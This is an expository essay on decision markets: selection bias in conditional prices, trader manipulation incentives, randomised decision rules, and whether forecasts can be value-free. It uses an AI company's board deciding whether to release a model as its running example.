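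The traders were acting sensibly. If coin B turned out to be all heads, its price would rise, the organiser would flip it, and they would collect $1. If it turned out to be all tails, its price would collapse and they would probably get their money back. Let x be the break-even price of coin B, and let c be the probability that the organiser cancels the trades if the coin is all tails. Then

x = 0.59 + 0.41cx,

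which gives

x = 0.59/(1 − 0.41c).

If there is no chance of a refund, x is 59 cents, and if a refund is certain, x is $1. A price of 90 cents implies that c is about 84%. This is only a rough estimate of what traders believed, since some may have bid less to avoid tying up their points. But even a small chance of a refund would put the coins in the wrong order, because x passes 60 cents once c exceeds about 4%.

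The rule still led to a good decision. By the close, traders knew which kind of coin B was, so the organiser would flip it only if it was all heads and otherwise flip coin A. The chance of heads was therefore 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%, much better than choosing either coin without that knowledge. The price was misleading only before the news, and only someone who acted on it then would have chosen the worse coin.

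Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading immediately, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing, so the decision and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If coin B is all tails, traders have a 50% chance of a refund, so its price should be about 74 cents. If the decision comes first, the organiser flips coin B.

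Choosing coin B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point when coin A lands heads 60% of the time. But if coin A landed heads 73% of the time, the rule would still choose coin B, and the chance of heads would be 14 points lower. The same problem arises when the board might bring a launch date forward at any moment while tests are still running.

The Manifold newsletter agrees that this kind of market is flawed but calls the example artificial because it requires traders to know the exact odds, the truth to come out before the decision, and the market's own prices to determine the choice. These conditions are less unusual for an AI release than the newsletter suggests. The hidden-tests example depends on news that affects the decision, not on exact odds or a market that decides, and important test results often arrive shortly before a launch.

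The newsletter also reports that Manifold's users played rock, paper, scissors against a single opponent, choosing their moves by decision market, and won 4–3. This is little evidence about the bias, since someone choosing at random would win half of such matches.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that both coin markets produce heavily biased prices. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision-maker acts on that information. He says a well-designed market can avoid this sequence, and he advises against designs that allow it.

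Hanson's earlier post *Decision Selection Bias* uses the example of a board choosing whether to dismiss its chief executive. With invented numbers, suppose the company will be worth $100 a share if the executive goes, and either $120 or $70, with equal probability, if the executive stays. Staying is worth $95 on average, so a board with no more information should dismiss the executive. But if traders expect the board to learn which figure is right before it decides, they know it will keep the executive only if the figure is $120. The price conditional on keeping the executive will then be $120, compared with $100 for dismissal. This selection raises the conditional price more for the option with more variable results.

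Hanson says he designed his own example as a worst case, and that the problem is "rare overall" when he varies the correlation between the two values. But that result covers only the distributions he drew, so it doesn't show that the problem is rare in real decisions. An AI release is probably one of the harder cases, because the developer knows much more than outsiders about what could go wrong.

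His remedies deal with different parts of the sequence, so a release board could combine several of them.

### Getting the information into the price

Hanson suggests giving insiders' information directly to the traders as an alternative to letting insiders trade. If the developer's employees did trade, and moved the price all the way to 1% after clean tests or 20% after bad ones, the price would show the true risk of release.

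A partial leak of the test result would only partly correct the price. Suppose the employees' trades indicate the right result 80% of the time. After trades that indicate a bad result, clean and bad results are equally likely, and the risk of releasing the model regardless of the result is 10.5%. But traders still expect the developer to withhold most models with bad results, so the price given release would be only 4.8%.

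Publishing a summary of the tests would work better and would not reward employees for leaking. The board does not need to publish the prompts that produced dangerous answers, as long as traders learn everything that could affect its decision. That includes informal information, such as a worried conversation between two researchers, which a summary could easily omit.

Another approach is to run separate markets for each test result. Anders_H notes that if everyone agrees on the hidden cause, these markets can supply the figures for a standard correction. Here they would give a 1% risk for release after clean tests, a 20% risk for release after bad tests, and an 80% chance of clean tests. Weighting the two risks by the chance of each test result gives an overall release risk of 4.8%. But ten yes/no causes would require 1,024 versions of each conditional contract, and people might disagree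 about which causes to include.

### Fixing the moment of decision

Hanson proposes announcing the time of the decision, measuring prices over a short, known period, and paying more for information just before it. Traders would then have less reason to worry that the board will learn something after they trade.

A responsible board wouldn't promise to ignore what it learned later. Suppose it approves a release on March 31, and a final test on April 2 gives the first clear evidence on whether the model is dangerous. If the board always stops the release after a bad result, the exchange will cancel a contract conditional on release whenever the result is bad, so the contract will trade at 1%.

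The board can solve this by conditioning the contract on its approval instead. The contract would cover any serious incident involving the model, whether or not the launch went ahead. With the figures in the table, its price would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.6%, which is the risk if the board approves the release subject to the test. A contract conditioned on refusal would be priced at 0.96%. Traders would then be forecasting the results of a decision the board controls, and the board would keep its power to stop the launch.

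Averaging prices over several weeks instead of a short period makes the result more expensive to manipulate, but it also includes prices that traders set before the latest news. A board that expects important test results should publish them first and then begin averaging, even though this delays the release.

### Adding an option to wait

For cases like the second coin market, where nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests opening a new market just before each possible decision time. The options would be coin A, coin B, or waiting. A choice of either coin would take effect at once, so no new information could arrive between the price and the choice.

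This suits a model release well when a useful test is nearly finished. Releasing now would carry a 4.8% risk, whereas waiting for the results and withholding the model if they were bad would carry a 1.6% risk. If the delay had few downsides, traders would favour waiting, and the price would roughly reflect the test's value.

But traders pricing the option to wait must forecast the board's later decisions as well as the model's effects. If the board held such a market every week for a year, with one contract each for release, refusal and waiting, it would need 156 contracts, and each would attract few traders. Releasing a model a week later will also usually lead to nearly the same number of incidents, so the difference in price might be too small to detect.

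### Random rejection

If a company tossed a coin to decide whether to release a model, traders could infer nothing about the tests from the choice, and conditional prices would show causal effects. Dynomight suggests doing this only occasionally. The board rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the board cancels all the bets and decides however it likes, including by looking at the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the board decides by tossing a coin.

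For dangerous models this would be reckless, since a model that had failed its tests would have a 1-in-40 chance of being released at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson prefers to randomise only in one direction, by randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the proposals the system would otherwise have accepted. He says this should give good estimates conditional on not adopting a proposal, though estimates conditional on adopting one might still be biased.

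A reader replied that the market would have to be conditional on the decision having been random, and the release example supports this. If the developer randomly withholds 5% of the models it was about to release, the price for withholding depends on which withheld models the contract covers.

| Contract on withholding | Price of an incident |
|---|---|
| All withheld models, with no random rejection | 4.0% |
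| All withheld models, with 5% random rejection | 3.2% |
| Only models withheld at random | 0.4% |

Random rejection barely improves the price if the contract covers every withheld model, because most of those models still have bad results. If it covers only the models withheld at random, traders are pricing the same kind of model that the developer releases. The difference between 2.1% and 0.4% is then the causal effect of release for the models the developer chooses to release. A regulator could use it to judge whether the developer's releases do more harm than good overall, but not to predict what would happen if the developer stopped screening.

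If bets count only when a case is selected at random, few bets will count, which makes trading less attractive. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a solution for markets on whether scientific studies will replicate. The organisers might give every study a 5% chance of being replicated and divide the payoffs by that probability, so that a bet counts 20 times as much if they select the study. Traders then have the same expected profit as if the organisers replicated every study. But selecting a study at random costs only the price of a replication, while rejecting an AI model at random can cost a year's sales. If a release is worth $10 billion, a 5% chance of rejection costs the company an average of $500 million per decision, and the company must actually withhold any model selected for rejection, even if everyone thinks it is safe.

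Close votes are an easier source of near-random decisions. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of election markets that count only if the result is nearly even, so that chance largely decides the winner. An AI company could similarly run markets that count only if its board votes 3 to 2. But a close vote can affect what happens next, as when a narrow election result leads to unrest. A split board may supervise a launch more cautiously than a united one. The prices would also apply only to borderline models, though these may be the ones the board most needs help with.

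### When the market makes the decision

Anders_H thought that an absolute commitment to choose whichever option the market favoured would definitely solve the problem in theory. The decision would then depend only on the prices, so officials' private information could not affect it. Hanson also recommends letting the market decide.

For a model release, a binding market would remove the bias caused by the developer's tests only by making the developer ignore them. Traders who hadn't seen the results would correctly price the risk of release at 4.8%, and the market would probably reject the model. In four cases out of five, the developer would be withholding a model it knew carried a risk of only 1%. A binding market is better than the developer's own judgment only if traders get the developer's information first.

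In January 2026 a critic argued that the bias would persist even then, using the example of a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly harm the economy, but traders might believe that the market would approve such a luxury only when the economy was strong. They would then pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the higher price would get the statue approved.

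Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, welfare is 0.75 in a boom and 0.25 in a slump, and the statue lowers it by 0.01 in either case. If traders think the market approves statues 80% of the time in a boom and 20% of the time in a slump, the price given approval will be 0.64 and the price given rejection will be 0.35, so choosing the option with the higher price means approving the statue even though it lowers welfare.

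The weak step is the assumption that approval is more likely in a boom, which the critic's mathematical model does not derive from the trading. At prices of 0.64 and 0.35, the market would approve the statue in booms and slumps alike. Approval would then be no evidence of a boom, and the contracts conditional on approval would be worth only 0.49.

Traders who realised this would sell until the price fell to 0.49, but the market could still approve the statue if contracts on rejection stayed at 0.35. Those contracts should be worth 0.50, yet anyone who buys a few will get the money back when the statue is approved. To profit, a trader has to push the rejection price above 0.49. A trader with enough money could do this and end up with contracts worth 0.50 that cost less. The superstition can therefore last in a thin market, but a rich trader has a reason to correct it. This also answers part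 of Dynomight's case, because traders whose own purchases push an option into first place can't treat its success as evidence that other people know something good about it.

The objection is more serious when traders hold different information. Someone who buys a contract on Monday doesn't know what others will reveal by Friday, when the market price determines the decision. If the news is bad, the price will fall and the exchange will probably cancel the trade, so it makes sense to bid above one's own estimate on Monday. Hanson's sequence of price, information and decision then occurs within the market itself. The last trader before the close has no such reason to overbid, but if everyone waits until then, the board learns little from earlier prices. The size of the bias depends on how much traders still have to learn from each other when the board reads the price.

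The critic also doubts that a little randomness would help. If a coin decided 5% of the time whether to build the statue, the chance of approval in a boom would fall only from 80% to 78.5%, and the gap between the two prices would shrink from 0.29 to about 0.28. These figures are correct if every bet counts. If the exchange cancels all bets except those on decisions made by the coin, the prices should be 0.49 and 0.50, and the board can see that the statue does harm.

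Traders would then have to tie up money in bets that are usually cancelled. One reply to the critic proposes that they post lottery tickets as collateral. A ticket that pays $1 only if a coin flip settles the decision should cost about 5 cents, so a trader could back $1,000 of bets with about $50. Honest traders could then correct small errors more cheaply, though someone would have to run the lottery and guarantee its payments.

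Very little evidence exists on how large the bias is in practice. Ford once ran internal markets on how well customers would like possible car features, with bets that counted only if Ford tested the feature. Traders were too optimistic about some features. The critic suggests they took a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit, but they may also just have liked the company's ideas. *Decision Selection Bias* ends with Hanson hoping to run laboratory experiments soon to find a reliable rule for using a history of conditional prices to make decisions.

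## Incentives to steer the decision

Decision selection bias can arise even when every trader reports honestly. A decision market also gives traders a reason to be dishonest, because their trades help determine which option the board chooses, and that choice determines which of their bets count. A trader can gain by steering the board towards the option she expects to make the most money on, even if she doesn't otherwise care which one it chooses.

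### A trader with no stake in the decision

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives programmer A a 60% chance and programmer B an 80% chance. A trader agrees with the market about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

If she raises the price for A to 70% and leaves B alone, the manager hires B, the exchange cancels her trades on A, and she earns nothing. But if she also sells contracts on B until the price falls to 65%, the manager hires A and the exchange cancels her trades on B. She keeps the expected profit from correcting the price for A, which is about $22 with Hanson's market maker and b at $1,000, while the project is 10 percentage points less likely to finish on time than it would have been with B. Manipulating an ordinary prediction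 market usually means risking money on the false price, but here she gets that money back when her trades on B are canceled.

The trader's information can also be bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but a trader knows that the true figure for solar is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she profits from having predicted that it would probably fail.

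The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose the market price of a serious incident is 1% for a full release and 2% for a staged one, and the board will choose the option with the lower price. A trader discovers that a full release carries a 5% risk, but she can profit from this discovery only if the board chooses the full release anyway. With b at $1,000, she can expect to make about $41 by raising the price for a full release to 5% and the price for a staged release to 6%, so that the board still chooses the full release.

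### Why every option needs a chance

Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed this problem formally, proved in 2010 that if a decision market always picks the option with the best forecast, a trader will sometimes do better by misreporting, whatever the scoring rule. They count a rule as encouraging honesty if a trader maximises her expected profit on the current trade by moving prices to what she believes. Even ordinary prediction markets meet only this modest standard, since someone who trades twice may gain by misleading people first and correcting them later.

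Chen and colleagues extended the result in 2011, proving that a payment scheme can make an honest report the uniquely best one if and only if the decision rule gives every option a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices are.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that at some final prices the board will never choose option k. Take two traders who disagree only about k. Nobody will observe k's outcome, so any given report earns both traders the same expected payment. The payments therefore can't make both traders strictly better off reporting their own beliefs about k.

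To show that the condition is also sufficient, Chen and colleagues construct a payment scheme. Let d_a be the probability with which the board chooses option a, let P_a be the trader's forecast for that option, and let s be any strictly proper scoring rule. If the board chooses a, the trader's score is

S = s(P_a)/d_a.

This is the same adjustment as in the replication markets, and it makes an option with a 1% chance count 100 times as much when the board chooses it. Before the choice, the trader's expected score is

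Σ d_a × E[s(P_a)]/d_a = Σ E[s(P_a)],

where the sums run over all the options and E is the expectation given the trader's beliefs about each one. The d_a cancels because an option that is less likely to count pays proportionately more when it does. The trader expects the same score as if the board could try every option and check every forecast, so she has nothing to gain by changing the board's choice. As in Hanson's market, she receives the difference between her own score and that of the forecast she replaced.

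The table shows how this applies to the two programmers. In the last column, the manager has a 99% chance of hiring the programmer with the better forecast and a 1% chance of hiring the other programmer.

| Trader's report | Programmer with the better forecast | Expected profit if the manager always hires that programmer | Expected profit with the lottery and adjusted payments |
|---|---|---|---|
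| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | B | $0 | $22 |
| Dishonest: A 70%, B 65% | A | $22 | −$33 |

With the lottery, the trader earns an expected $22 for correcting A's price, no matter whom the manager is likely to hire. The false price for B now costs her an expected $54, because there is a 1% chance that the manager hires B and she has to pay 100 times the usual loss.

### Releasing a model by lottery

The condition means the board must sometimes release a model it judges too dangerous. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of $10 billion and a 20% chance of a $1 trillion harm. Releasing the model one time in a hundred would cost an expected $1.9 billion per decision. Lowering the chance of release to one in a million would reduce that cost to $190,000, but the exchange would have to multiply payments on the release contracts by a million, so a bet that normally pays $693 would pay $693 million.

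Chen and colleagues prove that the sponsor's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing the least likely option approaches zero. A sponsor who would normally risk $63 million on a market could lose $6.3 billion if the board chose an option that had a 1% chance of being chosen.

Traders can face enormous losses too. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) propose contracts that limit traders' losses. Traders pay for the contracts in advance, and a winning contract pays $1 divided by the probability that the chosen option had of being chosen. In one of their examples, a trader moves the forecast of an outcome from 50% to 88% for one option and from 50% to 27% for another. The table shows the largest possible losses if the first option has a 1% chance of being chosen and b is $1,000.

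| Payment method | Trader's largest loss | Sponsor's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by the probability | $143,000 | $57,000 |
| Contracts bought in advance | $2,000 | $198,000 |

The contracts protect traders by moving the risk to the sponsor, who can't know the maximum loss beforehand because traders may buy any number of contracts on an unlikely option. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of this risk. Traders also get no refund on the options that the board rejects, as they usually would in a decision market.

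Traders must also believe that the board will obey the lottery. If they expect the directors to refuse to release a dangerous model that the lottery selects, they will treat its chance of release as zero, and the incentive to lie returns. Randomly rejecting some approved models can help with selection bias, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because a model that the market rejects still has no chance of release.

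A lottery is more reasonable when the board could accept every option. It might use one to choose between two sets of safeguards that it already considers adequate, or between launches in March and April. The board would then have good forecasts for a low-stakes choice, but it would need another method to decide whether to release the model at all.

### Paying for a recommendation

A board can avoid the lottery by asking an expert what to do instead of for a forecast of every option. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that a decision-maker who wants to maximise expected value can pay a single expert in a way that makes an honest recommendation the most profitable.

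Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, find that such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. An expert who owns shares wants the board to choose the best option. The board can also offer shares at a gradually rising price. The expert buys until the price reaches what she thinks another share is worth, and the price at which she stops reveals the expected value of her recommendation.

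The board can't strictly reward an expert for anything about her forecast besides an option's overall value without distorting her recommendation. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad option has one certain outcome. Under a common version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, she expects to score 0.1 if the board takes the best option and 1 if it takes the bad one. She would recommend the bad option because its result is easier to predict. So if a board wants to know both the overall value of a release and the probability of a particular disaster, it can't pay the same expert for both.

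For an AI release, the shares would have to reflect the harm to everyone, which company stock does not. They would also have to be small enough for the expert to cover the losses. A share of one part in 100,000 would earn her $100,000 from a $10 billion benefit, but she would owe $10 million after a $1 trillion disaster. If she had only $1 million, she could pay only a tenth of that debt, so she would have too little reason to fear the disaster.

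Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to profit from the project's failure, so the board would have to ban short-selling (betting that shares will fall). This conflicts with one attraction of Hanson's markets, that a worried employee can bet anonymously against a release. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's design, she could recommend withholding the model and hold a share in the result of that choice, but she couldn't make money from a disaster she had predicted. Their scheme also pays experts whose information turns out to be useless, whereas a prediction market pays people for improving the forecast.

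### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

Traders have no reason to steer a decision if their payments don't depend on it. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest that the decision-maker keep a piece of evidence secret and pay traders to predict it. For example, an AI company could commission private tests of two versions of a model, and traders could forecast the results. Before releasing either version, the company would open the results and pay all the traders. It would then combine the forecasts with its own evidence and choose the better version, and would never have to pick the worse one on purpose.

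A decision-maker with no evidence of its own could get evidence from an adviser by offering a share of the eventual profit. It could also ask two people for their evidence and pay them when they agree, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to stop them from giving the same answer on every task.

Wang and Pfeiffer assume that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the true quality of an option is fixed, and that the people who supply the secret evidence don't collude with the forecasters. They tested the first version only in a simulation, in which computer agents learned to choose between two options from signals that were right two thirds of the time. The agents did about as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence.

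AI testers often use the same benchmarks and may share blind spots, so their evidence would not be independent. If every test misses a danger, a trader who knows about it still earns the most by predicting that the tests will find no problem.

### Experiments with one and two traders

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people exploit cancelled trades. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Each participant knew how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, either 32 or 68, and traded in a market on each urn. A computer then chose an urn, aiming to draw a black ball.

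Each of the 398 participants in the first experiment traded alone for eight rounds under one of four rules. The experiment made manipulation easy. Participants had to pass a test of the rules, which nearly half of the candidates failed, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. When manipulation was profitable, it earned about five times as much as honesty on average.

| How the computer chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
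|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | No choice |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Participants did manipulate prices when prices affected the choice. In rounds where they could gain from lying, the combined error in the two prices was nearly 6 percentage points higher than when the computer drew from both urns. The other rounds showed no significant difference. But the effect on decisions was small. Even with nothing to gain from lying, participants who knew the right answer left the worse urn with the higher price in about 17% of rounds, so carelessness or confusion did more damage than manipulation.

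The random rule did not reduce manipulation, and it led to many more wrong choices. This counts against the particular rule that Teschner and colleagues used, which often overruled the price. A lottery that overruled the price only 1% of the time would have raised the error rate from 21.5% to about 22%. Participants also seem to have received ordinary payments rather than payments divided by the probability of the choice, so the experiment did not test the theorem's full remedy.

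In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the computer either tossed a coin or took the urn with the higher price. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation. If a trader pushed down the price of the better urn, the other trader could now profit by buying it back up. Because trading ended at a known time, someone could still have moved the price in the last seconds, but nobody seems to have learned to do so over the eight rounds.

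The evidence does not firmly support Teschner and colleagues' conclusion that a second trader eliminates the problem. Their estimate of the extra pricing error in the second experiment was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to 9 points. That range includes the 6-point effect from the first experiment.

The participants earned about $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and had no stake in which urn the computer chose, so the experiments can't show what professional traders would do with millions of dollars at risk and months to practise. Teschner and colleagues mention that the American Civics Exchange, a real exchange for political bets, awarded prizes based on prices at a fixed monthly deadline. Traders began moving prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to a random closing time. A release board could also use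 a random closing time.

### Developers, staff and rivals

Developers, their employees and their rivals care which option is chosen. Wüthrich, York and Parkes study this problem in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, using the example of a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the scientists have ties to construction companies, and others own property that would lose value if the city built a barrier nearby.

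Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no mechanism with a finite budget can guarantee exactly the decision the city would make if it knew what the experts really believed. The only exception is a trivial rule that ignores their beliefs. The result covers every combination of payments and decision rules, including rules that try to correct for dishonest reports.

The reason is that a small lie costs almost nothing under a proper scoring rule but still moves the decision. Suppose a board gives more people access to a model when the forecast risk is lower, and an employee gains c for each unit by which she lowers the forecast. If she understates the risk by e, a quadratic scoring rule costs her ke², where k is the size of the payment. Her net gain is

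ce − ke²,

which is greatest when

e = c/(2k).

The lie shrinks as k grows but never disappears. If each percentage point an employee takes off the forecast is worth $500 to her and k is $1 million, she would want to understate the risk by 2.5 points, so if she believed the risk was 2%, she would report zero. To reduce the lie to a tenth of a point, the board would have to raise k to $25 million.

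When the decision is proportional to the experts' average forecast, the worst distortion of the decision is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at least

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average forecast, and n is the number of experts. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a mechanism that comes close to this limit. It concentrates the payments where a change in the forecast would most affect the decision.

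A board can therefore reduce manipulation by paying more, responding less sharply to the forecast, or consulting more experts. A strict risk threshold is a poor choice by this measure because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the decision. Adding experts helps only if they don't bring more outside interests. If a board doubles the panel by adding employees who own as many shares as the first group, γ doubles along with n and the limit stays the same. Doubling the panel with outsiders who have no stake would halve the limit.

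Bribery is easier to guard against than an expert's own interests. A construction company that bribes scientists has to weigh the cost of the bribes against its gain from a larger barrier. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, for a family of decision rules, a large enough budget makes bribery unprofitable, so the experts report honestly. An AI developer would be harder to deter than most companies, because a launch can be worth so much.

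A city can always check its hurricane forecasts, because what it builds doesn't affect whether the hurricane comes. But a board that withholds a model never learns whether the forecast of what would happen after release was right. The board would have to deal with both the experts' outside interests and the problem of cancelled bets.

### People who write the proposals

Someone who proposes a policy has more ways to influence the market than someone who only trades in it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five tactics against blockchain organisations that use futarchy. The table adds a parallel for a market on an AI release.

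| Proposer's tactic | Why the proposal can pass | Parallel for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the promised work only if many people bet against the proposal | Holding up the price may cost less than doing the work | Add the promised safeguards only if opponents start to push the price down |
| Outbid the opponents | The proposer's private gain exceeds the losses on the trades | Spend some of the expected revenue on holding up the price |
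| Ask for approval before an important fact comes out | Traders price the cases in which the proposal passes, which are mostly the good ones | Seek approval while a safety test is still running |
| Keep the details vague | Sceptics worry that the proposer knows something favourable | Refuse to describe the safeguards |
| Threaten to cause damage if the proposal fails | Rejection now looks worse than approval | Threaten to move the launch to a country with weaker rules |

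If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels the trades, so an unsuccessful attempt may cost little more than the submission fee. In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need. To hold up the price, the proposer buys contracts from sceptics for more than they are worth and loses $400,000 on them, but still makes a profit of $600,000 overall.

A threat works even when every trader is honest and well informed, because once people believe it, approval really is better than refusal. An organisation with a reputation for never giving in might not receive such threats, but a market that only compares approval with refusal can't build that reputation.

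The post recommends enforceable contracts, markets that let outsiders bet against a proposal, and a lottery that separates the bets from the decision. It also recommends having reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts. But those reviewers could block their opponents' proposals and approve their own, so the organisation would again depend on trusting a few people. For an AI release, a regulator could review the proposals, and would at least have to answer to the public.

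These examples are hypothetical, and one reader doubted that the attacks would work. The reader argued that if an organisation approved a payment that wasted 2% of its value, traders would expect more such payments and might value the token 5–10% lower, which would defeat the proposal. The post's author replied that approving one bad proposal would not necessarily make the next more likely to pass, and that many token holders might rather keep their tokens than sell them at the lower price.

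### Forecasting first and voting afterwards

In Monroe and Waggoner's two-stage mechanism, members forecast each option's effect on outsiders, using bets or a prediction market, and then vote. Once the forecasts are in, the mechanism has four steps:

1. The mechanism creates simulated voters whose interests add up to the forecasts.
2. Members buy votes for or against each option, and ten votes cost 100 times as much as one.
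3. The mechanism adds up the real and simulated votes and picks an option by lottery. If A_k is the total for option k, the chance of that option is exp(A_k) divided by the sum of exp(A) over all the options.
4. Once somebody has measured the effect on outsiders, the mechanism pays the forecasters, dividing each payment by the chance that the chosen option had in the lottery.

The lottery gives every option some chance of being chosen, so it meets Chen and colleagues' condition. Forecasters expect the same payment whichever option is likely to win, so they have no reason to vote for the one they know most about.

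A member could still lie in the first stage to help a favourite option. But large lies lose a lot in forecasting payments, and nobody would give up more in payments than they could gain from the decision. Monroe and Waggoner show that in equilibrium no forecast is wrong by more than α times the largest personal stake, where α depends on how the designer sets the payments. Members still distort their forecasts and votes slightly, but the errors are small enough for the mechanism to work.

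With two options, expected welfare as a share of the best achievable is at least

1 − 2α/T − (4/T)^(2/5),

where T is the total welfare from the better option divided by the largest personal stake. If α is 1, guaranteeing 90% takes a T of about 1,300. When the better option is worth $10 billion, no member can then have more than about $7.7 million at stake. If a founder has $1 billion at stake, T is 10 and the guarantee falls to about 11%.

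A percentage can mislead when the possible harm is very large. The proof assumes that no option's effect on outsiders is below zero, so a board would have to count the worst disaster as zero and measure every other outcome from there. If that disaster is a $1 trillion loss, ordinary outcomes are worth about $1 trillion on the new scale. A 1% shortfall is then $10 billion, equal to the entire benefit of the release in the earlier examples.

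Monroe and Waggoner also derive a bound that depends on the difference between the two options, which this change of scale doesn't affect. If one option is $5 billion better and the largest stake is $7.7 million, the mechanism picks the better option at least 96.6% of the time. If the largest stake is $1 billion, the bound guarantees nothing. Even with small stakes, the lottery might occasionally release a model that the members' forecasts and votes had counted against.

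The guarantee is much weaker with more options. If members can choose among release, delay and refusal, the general bound for the voting stage alone is a third of the best achievable welfare. Other researchers have proved better results for very large groups.

The version with a prediction market assumes that members know their own preferences, that somebody can measure the effects on outsiders, and that the last trader knows everything the group knows. The designer must also know the largest personal stake to set the price of votes, but a director who would make a fortune from the release has good reason to hide that stake.

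## Whether forecasts can be free of value judgments

In Monroe and Waggoner's design, members forecast first and vote afterwards. Like the earlier designs, it depends on someone being able to make a forecast with no hidden value judgment. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep their values out of their conclusions. If forecasters can't either, a board that asks experts only for facts will also get some of their values, without knowing which ones.

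### Rudner's argument

Rudner's six-page paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues in four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, ethically as well as scientifically.
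4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) illustrates the third step before disputing the first. Suppose tests make it 95% likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, and equally likely that a batch of roller-skate ball bearings is free of defects. A manufacturer could reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine could paralyse children.

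Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the cost of wrongly accepting it, and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if (1 − p)A is less than pR, which means

p > A/(A + R).

If shipping bad bearings does 9 times as much harm as scrapping good ones, a manufacturer needs to be at least 90% sure that a batch is good before shipping it. That threshold rises to 99.9% for a vaccine if shipping a bad batch does 999 times as much harm as scrapping a good one.

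The philosopher Carl Hempel called this problem inductive risk. It is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and the seriousness of such an error depends on values. According to Douglas's *Values in Science* (2016), the debate that Rudner helped start produced the modern form of the value-free ideal. Under this ideal, social and ethical values may guide which questions scientists study, which methods they consider ethical and how people use the results, but not how scientists draw conclusions from evidence.

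Some reasons for keeping value judgments out of forecasts are political. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a similar view held by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West criticize AI developers for going further and choosing how much risk the public should bear. Another reason is the danger of wishful thinking, in which forecasters treat their desire for a model to be safe as evidence that it is.

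### Two ways to reject the argument

Jeffrey denies that scientists need to accept or reject hypotheses. A doctor might want a batch of vaccine for children, and a vet might want the same batch for monkeys. If a 95% probability that the batch is safe is good enough for monkeys but not for children, a scientist who declares it either safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would keep the vet from using a vaccine he had good reason to use. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to give both of them the probability and let each decide.

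The same is true of the release board from the first section. If a forecaster puts the added risk at 0.5%, Adams can still choose to release the model and Baker to withhold it. If she called the model "safe" instead, she would be taking Adams's side in a dispute about values.

Jeffrey admits two difficulties with this picture. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without probabilities. The second matters little here, since a board hires forecasters to give probabilities.

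The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. In his view, scientists deciding what to believe seek only the truth, so they don't prefer one answer to another or treat one error as worse than another. If the evidence is too weak to reject a hypothesis, they suspend judgment instead of accepting it. A scientist can therefore conclude that a chemical causes cancer without considering whether the government should ban it.

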